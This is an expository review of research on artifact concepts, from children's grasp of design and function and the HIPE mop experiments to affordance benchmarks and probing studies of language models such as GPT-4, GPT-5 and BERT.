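Children come gradually to classify artifacts by what they were designed for. Casler and Kelemen (2005) found that after seeing a tool used once for a purpose, young children treat it as being for that purpose and avoid using it for another, even when it would work. Kelemen and Carey date this behaviour to about the age of two. The behaviour shows that toddlers connect a tool with a lasting use, but not that they connect the use with a designer. By Kelemen and Carey's account, a two-year-old might count a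 flower vase as a glass because somebody drinks from it.

For years, experiments seemed to show that children hardly consider what an object is for when they name it. Experimenters showed a child a novel object, named it, and asked which other objects had the same name. Until the age of six or seven, children usually chose an object of the same shape over one that did the same thing. Kelemen and Carey criticize many of these studies for using functions with no natural connection to shape, such as rattling, absorbing or holding pins.

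Deborah Kemler Nelson and colleagues used objects whose structure made their function clear. In one study, two-year-olds handled a "gidget", a rectangular object with a hinged flap that slotted into its base like a puzzle piece, and then had to find another gidget. One candidate had the same shape but a flap that slid in like a drawer, while the other had a differently shaped base and flap but worked like the original. The children chose the one that worked the same way. Because that object also shared the original's mechanism, the result shows that children can look past overall shape, but not that they ignore how parts are arranged.

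An experiment by Susan Gelman and Bloom came closer to separating an object's origin from its material. They showed people objects with familiar shapes and said either that someone had made them on purpose or that they had come about by accident. Children aged three and older were more likely to use a name such as "hat" or "belt" for objects described as deliberate, and a word for the material, such as "clay" or "paint", for those described as accidental. The objects were the same in both cases, so neither form nor composition can explain the difference. But the children may only have believed that makers decide what their creations are, without thinking about function.

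Adee Matan and Susan Carey tested whether children understand intended function by telling them about objects that one person made for one purpose but someone else first used for another. For example, one character made a thing to eat dinner on, and another threw it to friends in the park. Asked whether it was a plate or a frisbee, four-year-olds were at chance in one study and only just above chance in another. Many had trouble remembering who had made the object and why. Six-year-olds remembered, chose the name that fit the maker's purpose, and gave that purpose as their reason, as adults did. However, half of the trials used names that mention a function, such as "rolling pin", which may have made the maker's purpose easier to connect with the name.

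Kelemen found an earlier understanding when she asked what objects were for instead of what they were. In her stories, one character designed a novel device for, say, squeezing lemons, and another later used it to pick up snails. A mixed group of four- and five-year-olds favoured the designed purpose about as much as adults did. In a later study with real objects, three-year-olds chose at chance, while five-year-olds chose the designed purpose 72 percent of the time. The five-year-olds in German and Johnson's study, however, followed the designer's choice of name but did not reliably follow the designer's purpose. Kelemen and Carey conclude that an explicit understanding of design develops between about four and six, and that people are not born with it.

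What children are told about an object's purpose can also outweigh its obvious physical properties. Cara DiYanni and Kelemen offered three-year-olds a choice between a pestle-like tool and a fluffy object for crushing cookies. Some picked the fluffy object, but only if an adult had misleadingly told them it was made for crushing cookies. The same claim did not mislead two-year-olds.

### HIPE theory and the mop

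Most of these studies pit two properties against each other. HIPE theory, which Sergio Chaigneau, Lawrence Barsalou and Steven Sloman tested in 2004, instead describes how four kinds of information work together. The letters stand for the object's design *history*, the *intentions* of the people involved, the object's *physical structure*, and the *events* that occur when someone uses it. The theory connects them in a causal graph:

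- design history → physical structure → outcome;
- user's goal → action → outcome.

The designer's purpose can affect whether a spill gets wiped up only by affecting what the object is like. The user's goal can affect it only through what the user does. Structure and action are therefore the near causes of the outcome, and history and goal the remote ones. If someone already knows that the object has absorbent cloth on the end and that the user pressed the cloth against the water, then learning why the object exists should not change their prediction. In symbols, with *O* for outcome, *S* for structure, *A* for action, *H* for history and *G* for goal:

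P(*O* | *S*, *A*, *H*, *G*) = P(*O* | *S*, *A*)

Philosophers of causation say that near causes screen off remote ones. If we know what an object is made of and how someone moves it, knowing why it was made doesn't help us predict whether it will wipe up water. Its history is useful when its structure is unclear, because an object that someone made for wiping up water probably absorbs it. This reasoning applies less readily to the object's name, since "mop" isn't a physical effect of cloth and movement, and people might care about an object's origin for its own sake.

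Chaigneau and colleagues tested the theory with stories about a mop, a pencil and a whistle. Musker and Pavlick (2023), in *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4*, reprint the stories, which they gave to language models. In the baseline mop story, Jane wants to wipe up a spill on the kitchen floor, so she makes something for the job, a bundle of thick cloth on a four-foot stick. Later John wants to wipe up a spill, sees the object, and presses the cloth end against the water. Each altered story changes one element:

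- **History:** Jane is clearing the attic and uses a stick to push rubbish into a box. The cloth catches on the stick, and the two fall to the floor together without her noticing.
- **Structure:** Jane makes the object for wiping up water, but uses a bundle of plastic bags instead of cloth.
- **Goal:** John is looking for food and absent-mindedly picks up the object, then presses the cloth against the spill.
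- **Action:** John means to wipe up the water but holds the object upside down and presses the bare wood against it.

People answered three questions on a seven-point scale: whether John probably wiped up the spill, whether the scenario illustrated the function of a mop, and whether it was appropriate to call the object a mop. Each drop from the baseline rating given below is an average over the three objects. The data come from *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in LLMs* (Musker and Pavlick, 2024), which charts the human ratings beside those of the models.

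| Element changed | Fall in rating: outcome | Fall in rating: function | Fall in rating: name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design history | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| User's goal | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| User's action | 3.6 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| Physical structure | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

For outcome and function, the two near causes mattered far more than the two remote ones, as the theory predicts. Action had the largest effect on function, partly because of how the question was worded. The question was whether a scenario illustrates what mops do, and a man pushing a bare stick into a puddle doesn't illustrate that. For the name, structure mattered most by far. Musker and Pavlick compare this with a bowl, which stays a bowl if someone uses it as a spoon but may not if someone flattens it.

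In the last column, people may have withheld the name "mop" because of the material or because the object could no longer be used for mopping. The structural change replaces cloth with plastic bags but keeps the bundle and stick, so it alters composition more than form, but plastic bags also fail to absorb water. The pencil story has the same limitation, since it replaces a lightly burned stick, which can draw a line, with one polished with sandpaper, which can't. A bundle of unfamiliar but absorbent material would help separate the two explanations for the mop.

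The experiment found only a small effect of history, but it may understate how much people care about an object's origin. In the altered mop and pencil stories, an object comes about by accident but is later called "the object that Jane had made". Anyone who took that phrase literally had a reason to ignore the accident. Musker and Pavlick point out a different flaw in the whistle story, where the improper action is to whisper the dog's name into a shell, which might well bring the dog.

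A second experiment changed only the remote causes, the object's design history and the user's goal, and left structure and action intact. Changing either one lowered the combined ratings of outcome and function, and changing both lowered them further. Structure and action therefore don't completely screen off the remote causes in people's judgments. People who already know what an object is like and how someone used it still rate it slightly lower when they know that nobody designed it.

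Puebla-Ramírez and Chaigneau (2011), in *Is the Centrality of Design History Function an Effect of Causal Knowledge?*, examined whether people value design history because they think it causes everything else. Chilean students read about objects from an ancient culture, such as a net of plant fibres that could catch fish or carry stones. Each of 24 students read 16 scenarios, which covered every combination of normal and altered history, structure, goal and action. They rated whether the object in each scenario was, for example, a fish-catcher. Structure had the largest influence, history had a smaller one, and neither the user's goal nor action had a reliable effect.

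In the second experiment, 30 students also learned whether the object had worked, so each rated 32 scenarios. History, structure and outcome all affected the ratings, but goal and action again did not. If students had reasoned along a causal chain from history through structure to outcome, the three factors should have had either equal weight or declining weight along the chain. Combinations that fit the chain should also have scored higher than those that didn't. Instead, outcome had more influence than structure, and no combination had a reliable effect beyond the effects of its parts. Puebla-Ramírez and Chaigneau conclude that design history matters to people independently of what they know about its effects.

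Structure had outweighed history before, but the two did not differ reliably in weight when students knew whether the net had caught fish. This could be because people had been using structure partly as a clue to whether the object would work, as they may have done with the plastic bags. However, the comparison is between different groups of students, and a name like "fish-catcher" draws attention to function in a way that "mop" does not.

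Chaigneau and Barsalou, in *The Role of Function in Categories* (2008), suggest why the evidence on function is mixed. They argue that function is a system of relations among structure, setting, action and design history, rather than a single property that an experimenter can add to or remove from a description. On their account, function influences classification and naming most when people understand how that system works. This condition fits the gidget, whose mechanism children could try for themselves, better than it fits the arbitrary functions in earlier naming studies.

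### When a known use hides other uses

An object's familiar use can make people slower to notice other uses that its properties allow. Psychologists call this functional fixedness, and the classic demonstration is Karl Duncker's candle problem. People receive a candle, matches and a box of tacks, and have to fix the candle to a wall. The solution is to empty the box and tack it to the wall as a shelf. People find this solution more easily if the box is empty from the start, although a full box has the same shape and strength. When the box holds tacks, people see it as a container and are less likely to notice that it could support the candle.

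Tim German and Margaret Defeyter tested children on a similar problem in 2000. According to Kelemen and Carey, six- and seven-year-olds had difficulty seeing that a box could be used as a step to reach a shelf, while five-year-olds saw this more easily. German and Defeyter argued that designed function is not yet central to younger children's concepts, so a box can be for whatever someone wants. When Defeyter later asked children how familiar objects such as bricks could be used, five-year-olds were also more likely than seven-year-olds to suggest entirely new uses.

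There are good reasons to doubt the explanation, though not necessarily the results. Kelemen tested three- to five-year-olds for both functional fixedness and a preference for designed function, and did not find the expected relationship. Defeyter herself found that the age difference in the brick task disappeared when the instructions made clear that new uses were welcome. Older children may simply have learned to give conventional answers. Five-year-olds' willingness to use objects in new ways is also hard to reconcile with the finding that toddlers avoided a second use after one demonstration. Both findings could hold if children prefer a tool's usual job but set the preference aside when a problem demands it.

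Whatever causes it, functional fixedness affects how researchers should interpret answers to questions about affordances. Someone who fails to suggest using a box as a shelf may know that boxes are rigid and strong but not apply that knowledge to the problem, so the failure doesn't necessarily mean that their concept of boxes leaves out rigidity.

### Whether an object survives the loss of its function

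Whether something is still the same object is a different question from what to call it. The philosopher David Rose reported in 2015 that people tend to think a material object survives alterations if it keeps its function. This would put ordinary opinion close to Baker's view that an object cannot lose its function and still exist. Rose didn't recommend that philosophers follow these judgments, because he thought they came from a mistaken habit of seeing purposes throughout nature.

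Another explanation is that people are more willing to say an object persists when a change improves it, and losing a function usually makes an object worse. Rose, Jonathan Schaffer and Kevin Tobia later tested the two explanations against each other and found that purpose, not improvement, directly influenced the judgments. Even so, a can-opener left intact after its users disappear keeps both its intended function and its ability to open cans, so people could consistently say that it survives while thinking that one altered until it stops working does not.

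DiYanni and Kelemen found that children called a mountain that nobody could climb any more "broken" and thought that someone should fix or replace it. Calling a thing broken normally implies that it still exists, as with the can-opener that has a seized wheel. The children's judgments therefore suggest that a person can care about an object's function without thinking that the object stops existing when it loses that function.

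Even for a single object, people's answers depend on the question. In the HIPE data, the pattern of ratings for the outcome question correlated at 0.99 with the pattern for function, but the outcome and function patterns correlated at only 0.64 and 0.60 with the pattern for naming. A language model could closely match people's judgments of what counts as mopping but not their judgments of which objects are mops. Similarity judgments, from which some researchers derive the dimensions they compare with image models, may follow yet another pattern. Researchers who call a model's concept of a mop "human-like" therefore need to specify which human judgment it matches.

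## Question-and-answer tests of language models

Language models answer questions in words, so researchers can give them much the same tests that psychologists give people. One study reused the stories about the mop, the pencil and the whistle. Most of the others used puzzles about what an object could do, often when the usual tool for a job is missing. These puzzles test how well a model identifies affordances (the uses an object allows), not which objects it would call a mop or a broom.

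### The mop stories with GPT-3 and GPT-4

In 2023, Musker and Pavlick gave the stories from the HIPE experiment to two models from OpenAI: text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, and the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Each prompt began with about 900 words of instructions and worked examples adapted from the human study. The model then read the normal story, followed by the altered ones in random order. It answered the same questions about outcome, function and name as the human participants. Its earlier answers stayed in the prompt, since people also remember what they have already said.

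When the models rated the stories from 1 to 7, GPT-4's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with people's, and GPT-3's had 0.67. (A Spearman correlation compares the order of two sets of numbers and equals 1 if the order is the same.) GPT-3 used the rating scale poorly, so Musker and Pavlick also collected yes-or-no answers, which gave correlations of 0.81 for GPT-3 and 0.88 for GPT-4. Even then, GPT-3 often misjudged which causes mattered most. HIPE theory ranks structure above history and action above goal. This makes six predictions across the three questions, and GPT-3's yes-or-no answers fit only four of them. GPT-3 did have some of the relevant knowledge, because when asked directly, it answered that a mop made with unabsorbent materials would not work.

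The naming question comes closest to asking what counts as a mop. Changing the object's structure had by far the largest effect on naming for both GPT-4 and people, while GPT-3's answers depended most on what the user did. GPT-4 also separated naming from function. Its yes-or-no answers about outcome and function correlated with each other at 0.95, but with its answers about naming at only 0.58 and 0.54, respectively, close to the human figures. GPT-3's answers to all three questions correlated at 0.93 or higher, so it hardly distinguished an object that failed to mop from one that wasn't a mop.

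As with people's ratings, the structural changes also remove the affordance, so the results don't establish that GPT-4 had a material representation of mops. In the whistle story, for example, a plug of resin blocks the shell so that nobody can blow through it. A model that named objects only by whether they could do their job wouldn't call the blocked shell a whistle either. The naming results do count against one kind of functional concept, in which an object is a mop only while somebody means to mop with it, because changing John's goal affected the naming much less than changing the structure did.

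The correlations come from averages over three objects, and results for other objects could differ. The human experiment was published in 2004, so GPT-4's training text may have included its findings. Musker and Pavlick suggest that the match may reveal a weakness in the test, if a system with no experience of handling objects can pass it. They don't take the match as proof that GPT-4 processes concepts as people do.

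All the stories take place in a world with spills, paper and dogs, so they don't show what GPT-4 would call a mop if people had stopped mopping.

### Choosing a substitute for a missing tool

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, asked people and models to choose a substitute for a missing tool. To draw a circle without a compass, for example, they could choose a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom or a stove. The teapot looks nothing like a compass, but someone could trace around its base. In a separate task, participants chose the object that went best with the compass. The expected answer was the ruler, which people associate with compasses even though it doesn't help draw a circle.

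| Who answered | Chose the associated object when asked what goes with the tool | Chose the workable substitute when asked to do the job |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude (2023) | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Random choices would be right a third of the time. Text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, was right only 8.9 percent of the time, so it must have favoured a wrong object, most likely the associated one. Yiu and colleagues conclude that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough to discover new uses for tools.

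Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) point out in *Reasoning about Affordances* that GPT-4 was 9.3 points behind the children, who were 10.5 points behind the adults, yet nobody had concluded from this that children struggle with the task. They wrote 20 new problems so that the answers could not have been in the models' training data. Each problem offered four objects, two of them associated with the missing tool. People averaged 88.2 percent in the second of two experiments. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 81.3 percent, or 86.0 percent when the prompt told it to assess each object before choosing. The 86.0 percent score did not differ reliably from the human average. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also from 2024, reached 81.0 percent with the same instruction, while the older GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet reached only 52.3 and 55.0 percent.

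Adding five more unsuitable objects lowered every score, to 79.1 percent for people and 71.0 percent for GPT-4o. Replacing the objects' names with pictures made little difference to the scores of people or GPT-4o, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score without the extra instruction fell from 75.3 to 47.3 percent. The objects and jobs were the same, so something about reading the pictures must have caused that drop.

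The weaker models' explanations are more informative than their scores. In one problem, the task was to sweep a floor without a broom, and the best available object was a wig. GPT-3.5 never chose it in ten attempts, explaining that a wig is a hair accessory and not a cleaning tool. GPT-4o chose it every time, comparing the strands to bristles. GPT-3.5 also rejected a swimming cap for carrying water because it "is designed to keep water out", although a waterproof material can also hold water in. GPT-3.5's answers resemble functional fixedness in people, since it cited an object's intended function as a reason to ignore its properties. Its explanations may not describe how it reached its choices, but they show that it had information about intended functions.

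GPT-4o could set aside a wig's intended function and reason from its form and composition when choosing it to sweep with. This doesn't show that its concept of a broom is functional, because choosing a wig to sweep with doesn't mean calling it a broom. A model that defines brooms by their bristles and handle could make the same choice as one that defines them by sweeping.

Multiple-choice questions also show the model the right object. *MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) instead required models to write their own solutions, such as rolling dough with a wine bottle. Of its 1,683 problems, 1,306 have a solution, and 1,073 of those require an unconventional use of an object. The 2023 version of GPT-4 gave an efficient solution to 18.9 percent of the solvable problems and an infeasible one, such as lifting an egg yolk with chopsticks, to 37.5 percent.

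On a sample of 323 problems, a randomly chosen person's answer was correct 65.1 percent of the time, and all seven models scored lower. Knowledge of objects does not fully explain this gap, because the sample included problems with no solution, which GPT-4 seldom recognized. When Tian and colleagues averaged over several attempts per problem, GPT-4 found working solutions slightly more often than people did, though its solutions were often inefficient. They suggest that functional fixedness may have hindered people.

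### Inferring a use when the object has no name

A model that reads the word "wig" can draw on information about wigs in its training text, including any unusual uses. *AFFORDANCE 20Q* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes this help by hiding the object's identity. In each game, the model must identify the target use from eight options, such as piercing or conducting heat. It can ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions about the object's physical properties, such as its material, shape, size and surface. A second model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, rejects questions about anything else and answers the rest from a list of the object's properties.

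The benchmark has 1,009 games covering 454 objects and 59 affordances. It excludes uses that depend on outside context, such as being a gift, or on a hidden mechanism, such as a microwave's heating. Every remaining use is therefore supposed to be inferable from the object's physical make-up alone. The games test whether a model can infer affordances from physical properties, but they are a poor test of whether it represents intended function, because a questioner could win every game without considering why anyone made the object.

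| Questioner | Games won | Average questions in games won |
|---|---|---|
| People | 64.2% | 10.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.9% | 18.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.4% | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.3% | 16.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.5% | 18.8 |
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 14.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 34.9% | 17.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 22.8% | 16.9 |
| Eight smaller open models | 14.9–27.4% | 8.6–18.6 |
| The same 20 questions every time | 24.8% | 20.0 |

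Guessing at random would win one game in eight. The human figure comes from five people who played 30 percent of the games, so it is less certain than the models' scores. The Gemini models from Google and the GPT-5 models from OpenAI date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

Jiang and colleagues also turned 295 of the games into single multiple-choice questions that gave the object's name. The models they tested this way picked the right use 54.6 to 75.6 percent of the time, far more often than when they played the same games with the name hidden. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a name lets models recall an object's uses without reasoning from its properties.

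That may be part of the explanation, but the two versions differ in more than whether the name is given. When the name is hidden, a model has to generate useful questions, keep track of the answers and decide when to stop, whereas when the name is given it answers only one question. The gap therefore reflects both weak inference from properties and weak questioning. The named version can also involve inference as well as recall, since a model given the word "knife" can recall that knives are sharp and rigid and then infer that they pierce things. A fairer comparison would list the hidden object's properties in a single question and leave out only its name.

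There is direct evidence of weak questioning. For each of the eight candidate uses, Jiang and colleagues took ten objects that have it, and after each answer they counted how many of the ten still fitted everything the model had learned. If *n*ₜ(*a*) is that count for use *a* after question *t*, the candidate's share of the remaining objects is *b*ₜ(*a*) = *n*ₜ(*a*) / Σ *n*ₜ(*a*′), and the information gained from the question is

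IGₜ = Σ *b*ₜ(*a*) log₂ [*b*ₜ(*a*) / *b*ₜ₋₁(*a*)],

where both sums run over the eight candidates. An answer that cut eight equally likely candidates to four would gain one bit. Models gained useful information from their first five questions, which were mostly about material and shape, but then almost nothing from the rest.

Better questions would probably not close the whole gap between the models and people. A simple program that always asked the question that most reduced its uncertainty about the eight candidates won 51.2 percent of games, using fewer than five questions on average. Its score was only about five percentage points above Gemini 2.5 Pro's and well below the human score. In one game about a hidden knife, MiniMax-M2.5 had enough information by its fifth question to identify piercing as the target use, but it chose another.

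The results for different uses also suggest that models have some trouble with inference. On average, they won 55.2 percent of games about conducting heat, where knowing that the object is metal is usually enough. They won only 3.8 percent of games about sinking in water, which depends on the object's material, whether it is hollow and whether it absorbs water. However, uses like sinking require more questions as well as more reasoning, so the difference could come from trouble with asking questions, with inference or with both.

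Jiang and colleagues then added rules to the prompt that linked uses to physical properties, for example that an object must be metal and pointed. The rules raised the success rates of the eight smaller models by 4 to 15 points but lowered those of most of the stronger ones. In about a third of the games, the target had no rule. Success rose by 17.7 points on average across the models when the target had a rule, but fell by 25.0 points when only other candidates had one. The models evidently relied on the rules, even though doing so sometimes made them less successful. This still doesn't separate the two weaknesses, because a model can get both what to infer and what to ask from a rule about metal and points.

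A model might win by identifying the hidden object and then recalling its use. To check this, Jiang and colleagues took 200 winning games from each of four models, showed each model its own questions and the answers, and asked it to name the object. GPT-5 succeeded in 9.2 percent of cases, and the other three succeeded less often. Exact identification is therefore unlikely to explain the wins, but a model that had narrowed the object down to some kind of blade could still recall what blades do.

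### When the properties contradict the typical use

In 30 games, Jiang and colleagues changed the hidden object's properties so that its typical use was no longer the right answer. For example, a bladed tool might become soft and flexible. One of the other seven candidates became the right answer, and the old one stayed on the list as a tempting wrong answer.

| Questioner | Original games won (of 30) | Altered games won (of 30) | Altered games in which it chose the old answer |
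|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 6 | 15 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 13 | 9 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | 15 | 0 |

The models rarely defaulted to the typical use, and two of them won more altered games than original ones. Thirty games are too few to rank the models, but the results are consistent with a system that relies on the properties it has learned about.

However, little in these games would have prompted the models to answer from a knife's usual purpose, because they never read the word "knife" and could rarely name the objects even in games they won. GPT-3.5, by contrast, had read the word "wig" before it made its mistake about the wig. A harder version of the altered games could describe a knife with a soft, flexible blade, then ask what it could do and whether it was still a knife. A model might say that it was still a knife even after correctly saying that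 it could not cut.

### Finding the part that makes a use possible

In *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) test whether a model can identify the feature that makes an unusual use possible. For example, a key can open a sealed box because its tip is rigid and sharp. They used GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, to build a database of almost 4,000 household objects, listing each object's parts and the properties and possible uses of each part. GPT-5.2 then wrote about 14,000 scenarios, each calling for one of these uses. The model being tested reads a scenario and the names, parts and properties of all the objects in the scene. It then has to choose an object and a part, and explain how to use them.

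Ten models from OpenAI, Google and other developers chose the right object in 51.5 percent of tasks on average, but both the right object and the right part in only 19.1 percent. GPT-5.2 scored 52.1 and 18.2 percent. Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model from 2025, did best, with 62.5 and 25.9 percent. In a sample of failures, another language model judged the most common problem to be physical, meaning that the tested model had chosen something with the wrong shape, material or mechanics for the job, or had attributed to it a feature it didn't have.

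These results suggest that models often choose a plausible object without knowing what about it would help. If so, a correct choice of object is weak evidence that a model has reasoned from an object's make-up to its use. People did no better than the models. Ten people with a background in science or engineering tried 100 of the tasks and averaged 45.0 percent for the object and 14.6 percent for the object and part together. Qian and colleagues attribute the low human scores to the effort of keeping many written descriptions in mind.

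When models chose the right object, they also chose the right part 37 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for people. Objects in the database have about seven parts on average, so a random choice of part would be right roughly one time in seven. Models and people therefore both had some idea of which part mattered.

A part marked wrong may also be a reasonable alternative to the database's answer. GPT-5.2 generated the answers, and language models checked that nothing else in the scene was better. When the ten people reviewed these answers, they rated the case for preferring them at 3.58 out of 5, which is favourable but not decisive.

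All ten models did worse when few objects in the database offered a similar use. An unusual use isn't necessarily harder to work out from an object's properties, so this pattern suggests that the models partly recall ways of repurposing objects from their training text. But Qian and colleagues did not measure how often each use appeared in that text, and rarer uses might also be harder because they depend on more particular conditions.

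CreativityBench also provides an estimate of how much having to ask for information lowers a model's score, which the *AFFORDANCE 20Q* games can't isolate. On a sample of 1,400 tasks, Qian and colleagues compared the usual prompt with one that made the model request each object's description. GPT-5.2's score for object and part fell from 14.2 to 8.3 percent, and Qwen3-32B's from 24.9 to 7.0 percent. Both models requested fewer than three descriptions on average before answering. The tasks were the same in both conditions, so the drop comes from poor searching, not from an inability to connect properties with uses. Poor searching probably also explains part of the gap between named and hidden objects in the guessing games.

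Telling models to reason more carefully made little difference. On the same sample, instructions to analyse the task, the properties and the possible uses in turn changed the scores by at most four points. In an earlier trial on 100 *MacGyver* problems, in which GPT-5.2 rated the answers, a similar instruction raised GPT-4.1 mini's average rating for physical accuracy from 3.44 to 3.54 out of 5. GPT-4o had gained more from such an instruction on the substitute-tool problems, where it compared only four objects and did not have to specify a part.

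### Uses that depend on other people

Most of these tests treat an object's use as following from its physical properties. *Affordance Benchmark for MLLMs* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes some uses that also need a functional context. For example, a postbox can be used to mail a letter only within a postal system. The benchmark, A4Bench, has 2,000 questions about pictures, which refer to "this object" instead of naming it. Some questions concern uses that vary with culture, time or the individual. For example, a stroller can seat an infant but not an adult.

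The best of 17 models, Gemini 2.0 Pro from early 2025, answered 18.05 percent of the questions correctly, while people scored between 81.25 and 85.34 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also from early 2025, was the best model on the questions about culture, scoring 24.6 percent, while people scored at least 78.8 percent.

These figures understate what the models knew. To count as correct, an answer had to include every right option and no wrong ones, and the models didn't know how many options were right. With credit for partly correct answers, Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 40.6 percent, against 23.6 percent for random guessing and at least 84.2 percent for people. Wang and colleagues also had experts revise questions until a model got them wrong, which partly explains the low scores. The culture score covers more than artifact concepts, since that category includes the meanings of gestures such as a thumbs-up.

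The postbox is still a useful example for a test in which an object loses its use. Suppose a country permanently closes its postal service but leaves the postboxes in the street. A researcher could ask a language model whether anyone can still send a letter with one, what its makers intended it for, and whether it is still a postbox. As with the abandoned can-opener, a "yes" to the last question could reflect either the makers' purpose or the box's familiar shape.

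A second story could separate those two explanations by describing the same object made for a different use. In a town that has never had a postal service, a foundry makes identical iron boxes to collect litter. A concept based on the makers' purpose excludes these boxes, while one based on form and composition includes them.

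## Probes and interventions inside language models

When a language model answers that a disused postbox is still a postbox, the answer alone doesn't show what information produced it. Researchers can use probes and interventions to look for that information in the model's activations.

### Fitting a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations contain information about what objects are made of. A probe for "made of metal" takes five steps:

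1. Collect a few hundred object names, such as "knife", "spoon" and "sponge", and run the model on several ordinary sentences containing each one.
2. At a chosen layer of the model, record the activations at the object's name and average them over the sentences. Each object now has a list of numbers, **h**. In Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries.
3. Label the objects using feature norms. The knife and the spoon get 1 and the sponge gets 0.
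4. Fit *p* = σ(**w**·**h** + *b*), where *p* is the estimated probability that the object is metal and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability. Fitting means finding the weights **w** and the constant *b* that give the observed labels the highest probability.
5. Score the probe on objects that played no part in the fitting.

For "used for cutting", the researcher keeps the same activations, changes the labels so that the knife gets 1 and the spoon gets 0, and fits new weights.

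The probe must be tested on new objects because, with thousands of numbers for each object and only a few hundred objects, some set of weights will nearly always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. As a control, the researcher can shuffle the labels among the objects and repeat the procedure. The shuffled probe should do no better than guessing on new objects. If it does better, something has gone wrong, such as the same object appearing in both the training and test sets. The difference between the real score and the control score is called selectivity.

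Most features are true of only a few objects, so a probe that always predicted "no" would be right most of the time. Researchers therefore often report F1, which is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). *P* is the share of the probe's "yes" predictions that are correct, and *R* is the share of the true cases that it finds.

### How a probe for use can succeed by reading composition

Imagine a test set of 100 objects, 20 of them for cutting:

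| | Metal | Not metal |
|---|---|---|
| Used for cutting | 18 | 2 |
| Used for something else | 12 | 68 |

Suppose the weights of a probe for cutting pick up only whether an object is metal, so that **w**·**h** + *b* is 3 for every metal object and −3 for every other object, and *p* is 0.95 or 0.05. The probe labels all 30 metal objects as cutting tools, and 18 of them are, so *P* is 0.60. There are 20 cutting tools in total, so *R* is 0.90 and F1 is 0.72. Labelling a random fifth of the objects as cutting tools would give an F1 of about 0.20. The probe therefore beats chance by 52 points, although the only information it uses about cutting is its link with metal.

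Shuffling the labels won't reveal that a probe for cutting tools is detecting metal instead, because shuffling also breaks the link between cutting and metal. Testing the probe only on metal objects is a better check. A probe that relies on metal will classify the spoon as a cutting tool along with the knife, so it will do no better than a rule that labels every object a cutting tool. The researcher could also add ceramic knives and steel ladles to the training set, so that metal no longer predicts cutting.

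A probe can similarly seem to detect what things are for when it only detects their category. Nearly everything people wear is clothing, so a probe that detects clothing will do well on "is worn" whether or not the activations contain anything more specific about use.

### Early probes of use and material

In *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018) tried to rule out this kind of shortcut. They studied word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, learned from the words that appear near it. They compared probes with a cruder method that averaged the embeddings of the known positive examples and counted the words closest to that average as positive. If a probe does much better than this method, general similarity between the objects probably doesn't explain its success.

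They expected "used in cooking" to be readable and "made of wood" not to be, because writers seldom have reason to mention that something is wooden. Both were readable. The "always yes" scores below are calculated from the numbers of examples.

| Feature | Examples with / without it | F1, always "yes" | F1, nearest words | F1, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in cooking | 142 / 61 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.98 |
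| Made of wood | 87 / 282 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.84 |

The probe for cooking scores higher, but the probe for wood beats a baseline of always answering "yes" by a wider margin. Sommerauer and Fokkens suspect that the wood result is misleading. Many of the objects not made of wood were animals and foods, so a probe could have done well by separating those from furniture and tools. They repeated the test with better-balanced examples for three other features, including "dangerous", but not for cooking or wood.

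Their results on a larger and noisier set of features also suggest that category matters a great deal. A small neural network used as a probe reached an F1 score of 0.90 on "is worn" and 0.85 on "is eaten", but only 0.37 on "protects", which applies to objects as different as helmets and fences. For materials, it reached 0.64 on cotton, which is common in clothing, and 0.28 on glass. Across these five features, scores depend more on whether a feature matches a familiar category than on whether it concerns use or material.

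*Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?* (Forbes, Holtzman and Choi, 2019) studied how objects' properties relate to their affordances, the actions people can do with them. For example, a person who hears that someone plugged in a robot can infer that it uses electricity. The best model was BERT, which Google released in 2018. It scored an F1 of 0.88 at matching objects with actions, compared with 0.82 for a simple rule based on the most common answers. BERT scored 0.67 at matching the same objects with properties, and only 0.37 at matching actions with properties.

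Functional properties such as "used for cooking" were the easiest to predict from actions, partly because "used for cooking" nearly restates the action "cook". Perceptual properties such as "smooth" were generally the hardest. Forbes and colleagues retrained all of BERT for each task, so the scores reflect what BERT could learn from their examples as well as what its activations already contained.

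They concluded that such models would need new designs, not more data, to reason between affordances and properties. Part of their evidence was that a human expert averaged 0.67 across properties, while BERT averaged 0.25. But when they pooled all the individual decisions, the expert scored 0.40, barely above BERT, and the expert judged only 50 examples. Later models make the conclusion look too pessimistic, since GPT-4o could compare the strands of a wig with the bristles of a broom.

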